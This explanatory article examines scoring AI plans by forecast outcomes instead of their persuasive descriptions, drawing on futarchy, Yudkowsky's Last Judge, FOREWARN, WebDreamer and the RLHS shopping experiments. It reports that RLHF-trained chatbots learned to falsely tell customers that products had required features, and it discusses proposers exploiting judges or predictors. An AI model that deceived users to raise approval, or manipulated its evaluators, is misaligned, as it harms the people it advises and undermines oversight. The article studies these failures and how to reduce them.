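# Judging AI plans by their predicted consequences instead of their written descriptions

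## What does it mean to judge a plan by its predicted consequences?

Judging a plan by its predicted consequences is a proposed way to choose among plans written by an AI system. A separate model predicts what would happen if someone carried out each plan, and a judge rates the predicted outcomes without reading the system's description of the plan. The proposal responds to the worry in AI safety that a system rewarded for a reader's approval can learn to write persuasive plans instead of good ones. The underlying idea, that predicting outcomes and judging their value are separate jobs, is older than today's AI systems. Versions of it appear in a 1970s dispute over police bullets, in a scheme for government by betting market, and in early writing on what goal to give a very powerful AI.

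### Why approval of a written plan can go wrong

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for ways to shorten its waiting list. The system writes a dozen plans, each with a paragraph on its merits, and a judge gives each plan a score between 0 and 1. The judge may be a person, but people read slowly, so developers often use a language model (a program that learns to write and assess text from a very large body of it) to estimate what people would approve of on reflection. The hospital then takes the plan with the highest score. The developers can also use the scores to train the system to write more plans like the high-scoring ones.

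Both uses favour whatever raises the score. Better plans raise it, as intended, but a confident tone may raise it too, and so may failing to mention that a plan shortens the patient list by removing everyone who misses one phone call. If plans that omit this rule score higher than plans that mention it, training makes the omission more common, even if nobody designed the AI to deceive. The judge cannot mark a plan down for a rule that its description leaves out.

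The words "on reflection" matter here because a judge's approval when reading a plan can differ from what the same judge would think with more knowledge. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what goal to give a superintelligent AI, illustrated this with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A grants his request but leaves him without the diamond. Someone who approves a plan from its description is in much the same position, with the added difficulty that an interested party wrote the description. Yudkowsky also gave an example of approval as a goal in itself, in which an AI's fixed aim is a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them. Such an AI may go on to fill the solar system with representations of reward.

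### Four parts and two scores

The remedy takes the sales pitch away from the judge and substitutes a forecast. It needs four parts.

The **proposer** is the AI system that produces candidate plans. The **proposal text** is its written description of a plan and the plan's merits. The **predictor**, or world model, is a separate model that takes a situation and a plan and forecasts what would follow. The forecast is one or more possible futures, with probabilities if the predictor gives them. **Rendering** turns a forecast into something a judge can read or watch, such as a summary, a table or a video. The **judge**, a person or a language model, rates how good those futures are.

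Write J(x) for the score that the judge gives to some material x. The ordinary arrangement gives a plan p its text score:

text score of p = J(text(p))

The remedy gives it an outcome score:

outcome score of p = E[ J(render(o)) ], with o drawn from P(o | p)

Here o is a possible outcome, and P(o | p) is the probability the predictor assigns to o if someone carries out p in the given situation. E stands for expected value, which is the sum of the judge's ratings of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

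In the example of Fred's boxes, suppose the proposer writes a glowing case for box A and a dull one for box B. A judge who reads only these descriptions gives A 0.95 and B 0.6. Now suppose the predictor has good evidence about the boxes and assigns probability 0.9 to the diamond being in B. The judge rates "Fred has a diamond" at 1 and "Fred has an empty box" at 0, so the outcome score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 for taking box A and 0.9 for taking box B. The descriptions don't affect these scores, since text(p) does not appear in the formula.

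Each term can still fail in its own way. The prediction, P(o | p), may be wrong. It may also be influenced by the plan's wording, which the design was meant to prevent, because the predictor has to receive the plan in some form. If it receives the sentence "take box A, which contains the diamond", a predictor that is itself a language model may be persuaded by the description and forecast a future in which box A contains the diamond.

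Judging a plan by its predicted outcome o causes problems when the forecast leaves something out. For example, a predictor may represent internally that Fred's diamond belongs to his neighbour, but forecast only Fred's delight. A judge who sees only this forecast will rate the theft as a success. A predictor's latent state is what it internally represents as happening, including facts its visible output omits.

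The danger with render(o) is a framing effect, where the judge's verdict changes because the same facts are described differently. "Nine patients in ten survive" and "one patient in ten dies" report the same fact, so a judge who rates them differently is responding to the wording. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for decades. Every rendering involves some choice of words, pictures or order, so every forecast reaches the judge in some frame. The formula also involves a design decision that is easy to miss. The judge rates one future at a time, and the ratings are then weighted by probability using simple arithmetic. If the rendering instead shows all the futures together with their probabilities, the judge also has to do the weighting, and the way the probabilities are presented can sway the verdict.

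Picking the plan with the highest outcome score is fairly harmless when there are two plans, but with a million it tends to pick one whose score is too high by mistake. The gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value is the selection error. Leaving out text(p) also means the judge misses any honest reasons and warnings the proposer put there, and may never learn that a good result depends on a lie. The score still depends on the judge J, who will misjudge outcomes even when the forecasts are accurate if J has bad values or no idea what a forecast future would be like to live in. Designs for guaranteed-safe AI go further and replace the judge's impression with a formal specification of acceptable effects.

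### Earlier separations of fact from value

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described a working case in *Science* in 1976, with no AI in it at all. The police in Denver wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact, and the proposal set off a public quarrel. Hammond and Adelman split the question. City officials, who had no special knowledge of ballistics, said how much weight they gave to a bullet's power to stop an assailant, to the severity of the injury it causes and to the threat it poses to bystanders. Ballistics experts, who had no special authority over the city's values, rated actual bullets on those three properties. A weighted sum put the two together:

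score of a bullet = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The officials supplied each w and the experts supplied each x, so in the terms above, the officials were the judge and the experts were the predictor. The procedure took no input from manufacturers' brochures.

The method depends on someone having picked the right properties. People arguing over police ammunition also raised its effect on police morale and on relations with residents, but the method gives zero weight to anything outside the three chosen properties, however much people care about it. Hammond and Adelman also had an easier problem, because they were comparing a short list of bullets, which could not adapt to the people rating them. An AI proposer that trains against the ratings can adapt to the raters and is not limited to a short list of candidates.

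Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the same division of labour for whole governments and called it futarchy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) describes a system in which voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. The government adopts a policy when market prices imply that welfare would be higher with the policy than without it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a mixture of a system for aggregating values and a system for aggregating information. He thinks it aggregates information poorly, and he would change only that part.

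In futarchy, forecasters lose money when they are wrong, a penalty that a model pipeline does not automatically include. But the penalty applies only to forecasts about policies that a government adopts, because nobody can observe the welfare that a rejected policy would have produced. An AI predictor similarly lacks evidence about the plans that the judge rejected.

Hanson also saw that pressure would move to the measurement of welfare, since a lobby that cannot sway the vote on a bill can still try to sway the number that settles the bets. He wrote that the agencies measuring welfare should ideally have enough redundancy and monitoring to deter most corruption, and enough independence that changes in other institutions do not shift the values they report. He also allowed "outcomes" to include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, so judging by consequences need not ignore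 broken promises and other wrongs committed along the way. But somebody has to include those wrongs in the measure of welfare or, in an AI pipeline, in the forecast. Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. His doubt also applies to AI judges, because describing a forecast future as "a shorter waiting list" already involves a view about which facts count.

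In his essay, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more and had thought longer, so far as their wishes would then agree. He also asks what should happen if such a system works as designed and still harms people. One possible safeguard is a Last Judge, an unusually tolerant and broad-minded person who previews the predicted final outcome before anyone irrevocably starts the AI, and returns a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

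The AI makes the forecast and a human being judges it. Yudkowsky thought this division suited how people judge. They often imagine a silly future and recoil from it, and he wanted to rely on their reaction but leave the imagining to something better at it. He did not think the safeguard was easy to get right, though. An American of 1800 who previewed the America of 2000 might have stopped it in horror, partly at changes that people now regard as progress. The essay also puts the Last Judge in front of weeping, bereft parents and "sage justifications in moral philosophy" for what has happened to their infants, and asks whether this is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten right answers. In the example of the parents, showing the judge only outcomes would not keep persuasion out of the process, because some of the people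 in the predicted future are making arguments. Limiting the judge's reply to a single bit does not limit what the judge sees. Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and called the role nontrivial to set up safely.

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes the human being out of the room. The definition in EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* is an approach that specifies an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this exact. The short form, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, comes very close to the outcome score:

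U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then takes the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w), given that it takes a. The worlds w replace the outcomes o, and U replaces the judge. The definition needs no rendering step, because a judge with as much time and computing power as they could want doesn't need a summary.

The idealised judge in Christiano's version is a mathematical model of one person's brain in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power. Nobody has to run the model. It defines a quantity, as "the number of primes below some enormous bound" does, and the AI estimates that quantity as well as it can. Whether the quantity is a good goal for the AI depends on many small choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) discusses whether the model brain should get hungry. Hunger makes people less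 charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what grounds empathy, which is a reason to include it. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises Christiano for formalising a way to hand the hard philosophical work to simulated people while leaving the work itself undone. Christiano did not think his proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, only the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

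Commenters on Christiano's *formalizing value extrapolation* raised a problem that also applies to AI judges. The simulated judge outputs a number, and the AI tries to make that number large. One commenter worried that the AI could influence the judge without sending it any messages. If the judge reasons about what the AI will do, the AI's dispositions affect the judge's conclusions, and the AI might steer the judge towards a definition of value that is easy to satisfy. Another commenter answered that the judge's program should take no input, so that the judge is boxed to protect it from the AI, instead of the AI being boxed as usual.

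A judge who rates forecasts is still indirectly exposed to the plan, because the forecast comes from a predictor that has seen the plan, and someone or something has to put that forecast into words or pictures. Withholding the proposal text removes the proposer's most obvious way to influence the judge. This could eliminate the manipulation, or it could shift it to the predictor and the presentation of the forecast, where the judge may be less likely to notice it.

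## How does a plan get from proposal to forecast to verdict?

An invented example shows how much can change when the judge stops reading the proposal text. A river town that floods every few years asks an AI system for help, and the proposer returns two plans. Plan A raises a levee, an earth bank that keeps the river in its channel. Plan B moves the lowest-lying neighbourhood to higher ground. Plan A's text is dry and includes a paragraph on what happens if water comes over the top. Plan B's text describes a riverside park and families who never have to watch the water level again. From these texts, the judge gives plan A 65 out of 100 and plan B 85.

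The predictor gives two possible outcomes for each plan, and the judge scores a short description of each outcome instead of the plan itself.

| Plan | Text score | Forecast outcomes and the judge's ratings | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: levee | 65 | 0.9 chance the levee holds (70), 0.1 chance the river overtops it (10) | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 |
| B: relocation | 85 | 0.6 chance the residents resettle well (80), 0.4 chance many refuse to leave and the town pays for two half-empty districts (20) | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 |

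The ranking reverses. The relocation text describes a possible future, rated 80, but omits the 0.4 chance that many residents stay. The levee's score hardly changes because its text already stated the risk clearly.

The reversal depends on the predictor's estimate that a good resettlement has a 0.6 chance. If that chance is p, plan B scores 80p + 20(1 − p), which exceeds 64 when p is above about 0.73. A proposer that can no longer impress the judge could therefore still win by raising that one probability.

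### From plan to forecast

The format of the plan given to the predictor determines how much of the proposer's wording reaches it. A prose version might read "move the 400 riverside households, who are eager to leave". A structured version would list only the action, place, number of households, date and budget, leaving out the claim that residents are eager. A levee plan could even be given as executable steps, with the levee's height and route entered into a river simulator. Moving further from prose leaves less room for persuasion, but it can also omit details that matter, such as how officials approach the residents, which may decide whether they agree to leave.

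Existing systems differ widely in how much text about a plan can reach the predictor, though their designers were mostly trying to make robots and software agents more competent. *Do What You Say* (2025) runs a robot's candidate motions in ten parallel copies of a simulated environment, and that kind of simulator doesn't use persuasive text. Agents that operate websites usually pass the predictor short commands, such as clicking a numbered button. For agents that operate a computer, *R-WoM* (2025) defines each candidate as an action together with the reasoning the agent wrote before choosing it. A predictor that reads this reasoning is reading something close to proposal text, even if it wasn't meant to persuade.

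Predictors also differ in how they describe the world. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys predictors that express their forecasts as text, and sorts them into those that use ordinary language, structured records or program code. Ordinary language is the most flexible but does little to keep a forecast consistent. Code gives the same answer every time, but only works where someone can write down the rules. The flood example needs both, because a program can calculate how water moves but not how residents will behave. Li and colleagues consider the combination of a code layer and a language-model layer underexplored.

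A designer then has to decide whether the predictor returns one future or several. If the town's predictor returned only the most likely future for each plan, the levee would score 70 and relocation 80, and relocation would win again. The judge would never see the 0.4 chance of failure. Drawing several forecasts for each plan and averaging their ratings fixes this, but takes more computing.

The horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast runs, can matter just as much, so whoever sets it has a good deal of influence over the verdict. A 1% yearly risk of overtopping adds up to a chance of roughly 0.1 over ten years and about 0.4 over fifty. With the fifty-year figure, the levee's score falls to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46. The main uncertainty about relocation is whether people will move, which becomes clear in the first few years, so its forecast could stay much the same. Relocation would then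 win by 56 to 46, with no change in anyone's facts or values.

A longer horizon isn't always better, because each predicted step builds on the errors of the one before. But a very short one can show the judge no difference between the plans. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, encountered this problem with robot motions, which often look alike at first. They get a longer forecast by alternating between two models. The robot's control program proposes a short burst of movement, the world model predicts what the cameras would show afterwards, and the control program proposes its next burst from that prediction. The forecast therefore covers what the control program would go on to do as well as how the world would respond.

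### From forecast to verdict

The judge may see only a small part of a forecast. In *Do What You Say*, it gets a picture of the scene at the start and pictures from two cameras at the end. These are enough to check whether the robot is holding the right object, but not to evaluate what happened in between.

Many systems also show the judge the proposed action. The prompt in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) lists each candidate action beside its forecast, labels the forecasts as uncertain, and allows the model to write a new action if none of the candidates is good enough. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) compares actions in pairs, with or without a predicted next state for each. Showing the action makes sense when the aim is a more capable agent, because the judge can use the extra information. It protects less well against a persuasive proposer,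 because part of the proposer's output still reaches the judge directly.

The simplest way to use a verdict is to rank the candidate plans and carry out the best one. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) uses its judge only for ranking because the alternative is impractical. The system could in principle use the judge's score to adjust a robot's motion directly, but this would mean tracing the score back through several large models, which takes a lot of computation and may be unstable. The weakness of ranking is that it always selects a plan, even when all the candidates are bad.

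A veto instead rejects any plan that falls below a set standard. If the town rejects any plan that scores below 60, the levee passes and relocation fails. If it rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of an outcome rated below 25, both fail and the proposer has to try again. Predictive guardrails, which block an agent's action when its forecast looks harmful, are vetoes of this kind. Some systems also explain the refusal. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 system called WAC, in which a judge with low confidence in every candidate sends them back with its reasons, and the agent writes new ones. This improved results on a set of web tasks, but each refusal also gives the proposer more information about what the judge will accept.

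The verdict can also serve as a reward in training, as in hindsight simulation, where evaluators see a simulated outcome of an AI's advice before rating it. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) does something similar for agents in text-based household and science tasks. During training, the agent writes several responses to the same situation, a world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and the method estimates how promising each resulting situation is. A forecasting error matters more in training than in ranking, where it may lead to one bad choice, because the proposer learns to produce more of the plans that trigger the error.

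### FOREWARN, a robot system that separates the two jobs

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear working example of the pipeline. Its system, FOREWARN, steers a robot arm whose control program has learned several ways of doing a task but doesn't reliably pick the right one. When serving a guest a cup of water, the arm may take the cup by the handle, put its fingers in the water or knock the cup over. FOREWARN is meant to select the right motion without retraining the control program. Its judge is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, because such models have learned a fair amount about what guests would want.

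The researchers separated foresight from evaluation because the judge had little basis for predicting what a plan would lead to. A robot's plan is a list of gripper positions and rotations, while the judge was a vision-language model, which learns from text and pictures. Training it to choose good plans directly would have taken many robot trials and a lot of human labelling. They also expected checking a plan to be easier to learn than producing one, so they left prediction to a model that had learned from the robot's own movements. Persuasion was not a concern, since a control program that outputs gripper positions has no way to argue for them.

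The proposer learned each task from 100 demonstrations by a person operating the arm. To act, it generates 100 candidate motions, which FOREWARN groups into six typical ones. The predictor is a world model trained on those demonstrations and on 250 recorded attempts per task, including failures. It compresses the camera images into a set of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how these numbers would change over the next 64 steps of each motion.

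The hard part was rendering the forecast in a form the judge could use. The obvious method is to turn the predicted numbers back into images and show them to a strong vision-language model. When Wu and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, its descriptions of what the robot did were right only 36% of the time for a cup task and 33% for a task with a bag of chips. With real camera images of the motion, they were right 61% and 43% of the time, so poor predictions were only part of the problem. GPT-4o often missed details such as which part of the bag the gripper was touching.

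FOREWARN uses the world model's latent states instead of images. Wu and colleagues took a smaller vision-language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, and replaced its image-processing part with a connection to those states. They then trained it on hand-written descriptions of recorded motions, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". Its descriptions of predicted motions were right 87% of the time for the cup and 75% for the bag, compared with 37% and 36% for a version that used the motion plan directly, without a world model. After describing each of the six motions, the same vision-language model uses the descriptions and the task instruction to pick one. The whole process takes 3.7 seconds.

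Wu and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: grasping a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and moving a fork into a bowl. They ran each method 20 times per task, first with the original instructions and then with new ones that changed what counted as a good result. The original cup instruction was to serve water to a guest, which favours grasping the handle. The new one warned that the handle was oily, which favours grasping the rim. The emphasis of the bag instruction changed from not crushing the chips to not dropping the bag, and that of the fork instruction changed from hygiene to a firm grip.

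| Method | Cup, bag, fork: original instructions | Cup, bag, fork: new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |
| World model, with a simple classifier that predicts success or failure | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| World model, with a vision-language model that picks a plan without describing it | 80%, 40%, 50% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
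| Vision-language model without a world model | 40%, 20%, 20% | 30%, 50%, 20% |

The most informative comparison is with the classifier, which did as well as FOREWARN under the original instructions but failed every time once the handle was oily. Its training labels marked motions as successes or failures under the original instruction, so it had not learned to predict outcomes separately from judging them by the old standard. FOREWARN's predictor didn't have to change with the goal, because only the vision-language model took the instruction as input. The Denver officials could likewise have changed their weights without asking the ballistics experts for new ratings. With only twenty trials, a difference of ten percentage points in the table may be chance, but the classifier's fall from 80% to 0% is very unlikely to be.

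FOREWARN can also veto a single motion if it judges, before the robot moves, that the motion would fail. Its judgments were right in 83% of cases under the original instructions and 75% under the new ones, while the classifier fell from 85% to 23%. Wu and colleagues traced most of the system's failures to imprecise predictions by the world model, which they thought the small amount of training data made worse.

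FOREWARN departs from the full outcome score in two ways. First, its world model can represent a range of futures, but FOREWARN uses only the most likely one for each motion, a shortcut that would rank relocation first again in the flood example. Second, the model that describes each future also receives the task instruction, which indicates the result the user wants. A design meant to resist manipulation would probably withhold that instruction from the model writing the descriptions.

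FOREWARN also assumes that at least one of the six motions is good. Yuan and colleagues, two of whom worked on FOREWARN, found that a judge may choose a faulty motion when it should reject them all. Their version adds the option "none of the above" and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to estimate how far to trust a model's stated confidence. The method returns a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. If the set holds one motion, the robot carries it out. If it holds several, the robot asks the user what they meant, and if it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks for a person to correct it. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement over uncalibrated methods when instructions were ambiguous.

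### Agents that use websites and computers

Software agents have a strong reason to predict the results of their actions, because many actions online, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with WebDreamer, which uses language models for every step. One call to a model proposes a few actions, another discards the irrelevant ones, and a third predicts in a sentence or two what would change on the page after each remaining action. A judge then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent takes the action with the highest average over several simulations. In one example, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a search box, and clicking "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8.

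With GPT-4o in these roles, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks on a test set of self-hosted websites, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted without looking ahead. On two sets of tasks on live websites, the rates rose from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%. An agent that explored by clicking through the real site and then backing out did slightly better on the self-hosted sites (26.2%), but it took four to five times as long and needs a site that the tester can reset. Gu and colleagues also had the judge rate the proposed actions directly, without forecasts. This helped a little but did much worse than the full system, which suggests that the forecasts themselves were useful.

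Looking one step ahead worked best. At two and three steps, the simulation began to include actions that the predicted page didn't offer, and every candidate started to look like a reasonable route to the goal. Longer forecasts were more favorable even though no proposer was trying to make them so.

Li and colleagues' survey covers many successors. SimuRA (2025) keeps a summary of the situation in ordinary language and scores high-level actions against it. CUWM (2026), a system for computer interfaces, first predicts in words how the screen would change and then generates the next screenshot, so the agent can choose the action whose predicted screen best fits the goal. SWE-World (2026) writes a simulated test report for each proposed code change and picks the change with the best report before anyone runs the real tests.

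*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more sceptical result about how much forecasts add when other information is available. An agent worked through 360 everyday desktop tasks, proposing three actions at each step, and a judge picked one. To find the most that a visual predictor could contribute, the researchers saved the state of the virtual computer, carried out each action, took a real screenshot for the judge and reset the machine. With Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge and a limit of 50 steps, two steps of this perfect foresight raised the success rate from 47.4% to 50.6%. When the agent and judge also had a tutorial for the task, the rate was 57.4% without foresight and 57.7% with it. Forecasts written by a language model did no better than the tutorial alone, and sometimes did worse.

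They also adapted WebDreamer to the desktop and tested it without tutorials. It made almost no difference with 50 steps and lowered the success rate by two to four percentage points with 15, whereas Gu and colleagues had seen clear gains on the web. The newer result suggests that the earlier gains may not carry over to a new setting, but it doesn't show that they were a mistake, because the studies used different models and tasks.

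Nguyen and colleagues then used another AI model to sort 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had real screenshots of what would happen next. The most common fault was misjudging whether the task was finished, which made the agent stop too early. The second most common was failing to see from the screenshots what remained to be done. The judge also often chose an action that had already failed. A better predictor would have helped these judges very little, but they all came from one family of models and had no special training in reading forecasts, so better judges may get more out of the forecasts.

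## Does showing a judge simulated outcomes make AI advice more truthful?

The robots and web agents described above used forecasts to choose their actions, but none of them had learned to win over a judge. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that case by training small language models to advise shoppers. Some models learned from ratings that a judge gave straight after each conversation, and others from ratings given after the judge saw a simulated outcome. The first group learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The second group did this much less, and their customers made better purchases.

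The first method is a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. The second is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

### Foresight value and hindsight value

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. Someone who has just ordered a TV on a chatbot's advice is happy with the advice if she expects to like the TV, and her expectation rests largely on what the chatbot told her. Liang and colleagues call the result she expects the foresight value:

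foresight value = E[ U ], with the state of the world s drawn from b(s | z)

U is her utility, meaning how good the eventual result is by her own preferences. z is her state of mind after the conversation, and b is what she believes about the world in that state. The chatbot's words change z, and therefore b, so the chatbot can raise its score by improving her opinion of the purchase without improving the purchase.

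The hindsight value replaces her belief with the predictor's:

hindsight value = E[ U ], with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here w is the information the predictor has. The designer can keep the conversation out of w, which for a language model means leaving it out of the prompt. The customer's state of mind still determines what she buys, but it no longer affects the estimate of how the purchase turns out.

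Suppose the product data imply a 90% chance that a TV lacks 8K resolution, which the customer insists on. A TV with 8K is worth 1 to her, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot assures her that the TV has 8K, she becomes 95% confident of it and buys the TV. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0 either way. Lying is therefore rated higher than honesty under foresight but lower under hindsight.

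Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can be the chatbot's own underlying model rather than a second, more trustworthy AI. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, and the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. But the chatbot can still learn to exploit errors it didn't cause. If the simulator wrongly gives the TV a 70% chance of having 8K, recommending it has a hindsight value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training will favour the recommendation.

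The theory also covers how far ahead a simulation needs to run. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, a comparison of two chatbots based on N simulated steps can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 for N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary feedback, about 3.1 for ten steps and about 0.05 for fifty. The formula measures only what the simulation leaves out. It assumes that the simulated steps are accurate, and long forecasts often aren't.

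### The shopping experiment

Each scenario gave a customer three options and a required feature, such as 8K resolution for a TV. Every option had a price and eight other features, each listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see all of this, but the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. Liang and colleagues built similar scenarios for restaurants and online courses, with ten categories in each setting. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A much larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as customer, simulator and judge.

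To produce training data, the simulated customer consulted chatbots from two stores, decided what to buy, if anything, and picked the store with the better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons in each setting. Under RLHF, the customer compared the stores right after the conversations, while under RLHS it first saw the simulated result of its purchase. With partial hindsight, the customer learned only part of the outcome, such as whether the chosen item had the required feature, much as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, it received all the outcome information.

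The researchers trained the chatbots on these comparisons in two main ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a chatbot more likely to produce the preferred conversations and less likely to produce the rejected ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict the judge's preferences, then has the chatbot generate new answers and adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly.

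Liang and colleagues' measure of success, true utility, depends only on the purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one scenario, the required feature was 8K resolution. Two TVs had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77. A third TV cost $1,010 and had no resolution listed. An RLHF chatbot told the customer that this TV had 8K, and the customer bought it. An RLHS chatbot recommended the $1,438 TV.

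The results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting were as follows. The satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1, like true utility.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

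An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they required, since no other result scores below zero. These customers gave almost the highest possible satisfaction ratings. Partial hindsight removed most of the gap between satisfaction and utility, but average utility was still only 0.18, slightly above the 0 that customers would have scored by buying nothing. Liang and colleagues report that oracle hindsight aligned ratings with utility, and that restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern as shopping.

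The last row tests the claim that a chatbot's own model can be the simulator. Utility was a little lower than with the larger simulator, though the margins of error overlap slightly, and far higher than the −0.71 from immediate ratings. This is good evidence that a weak simulator can be enough when the forecasts are this simple. The simulated outcomes were already part of the stored comparisons before PPO began, so fine-tuning the chatbot could not affect the simulation.

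*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, helps explain why the RLHF chatbots misled people. The researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest option. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B wrongly claimed that this option had the required feature in 20.9% of cases where the data did not specify it, and in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent. After RLHF, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had mostly left the model's knowledge intact but weakened its commitment to reporting it, which suggests that such an adviser needs a better incentive more than better information.

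### Tests with people and on other tasks

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet and a list of products with hidden features, and asked the chatbot about the feature or the price. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service. After that, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The researchers calculated a regret rate from those choices.

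| | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost identically, so a judge who had only the conversation had very little chance of telling which chatbot gave better advice. These first ratings correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot, but not significantly for the RLHF chatbot.

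In the study, people tested the finished chatbots, but the ratings used to train them came from Llama-3.1-70B. To check whether the model could stand in for people, the researchers had 30 people compare two stores in each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in eighteen.

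The researchers also tested whether chatbots that had learned honesty about TVs were more honest on tasks unrelated to shopping. On the hallucination questions in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. Most of the gain came from question answering (0.41 to 0.52) and summarising (0.42 to 0.51), with almost none in dialogue or multiple-choice questions. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented facts in text, question-answering accuracy was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after RLHF and 0.58 after RLHS, so the harm from RLHF was clearer than any benefit from RLHS. The model also refused requests for private email addresses more often after RLHS (0.71) than before training (0.62) or after RLHF (0.58). The differences are modest and the paper gives no margins of error for them, but most favour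 RLHS.

### How much of the problem the experiment covers

In the theory, the simulator doesn't see the conversation, but the judge still reads it. The simulated customer took part in the conversation before learning the outcome, and Liang and colleagues' published comparison prompt contains both stores' dialogues in full. In the notation used earlier, the judge's score is closer to J(text(p), render(o)) than to J(render(o)). The experiment therefore tests the effect of giving a judge a forecast in addition to the proposal text. No version shows the judge only the outcome, so we can't tell how much the chatbot's manner still affected the ratings.

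The RLHS chatbot still gave at least one kind of misleading advice. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, at $950 and $770. The chatbot described the $950 one as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight showed that the racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper machine would have done as well. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices. Oracle hindsight would address it in a shop with three dishwashers. For most advice, though, nobody can list everything the adviser might have recommended, and an outcome can look fine on its own even when a much better alternative existed.

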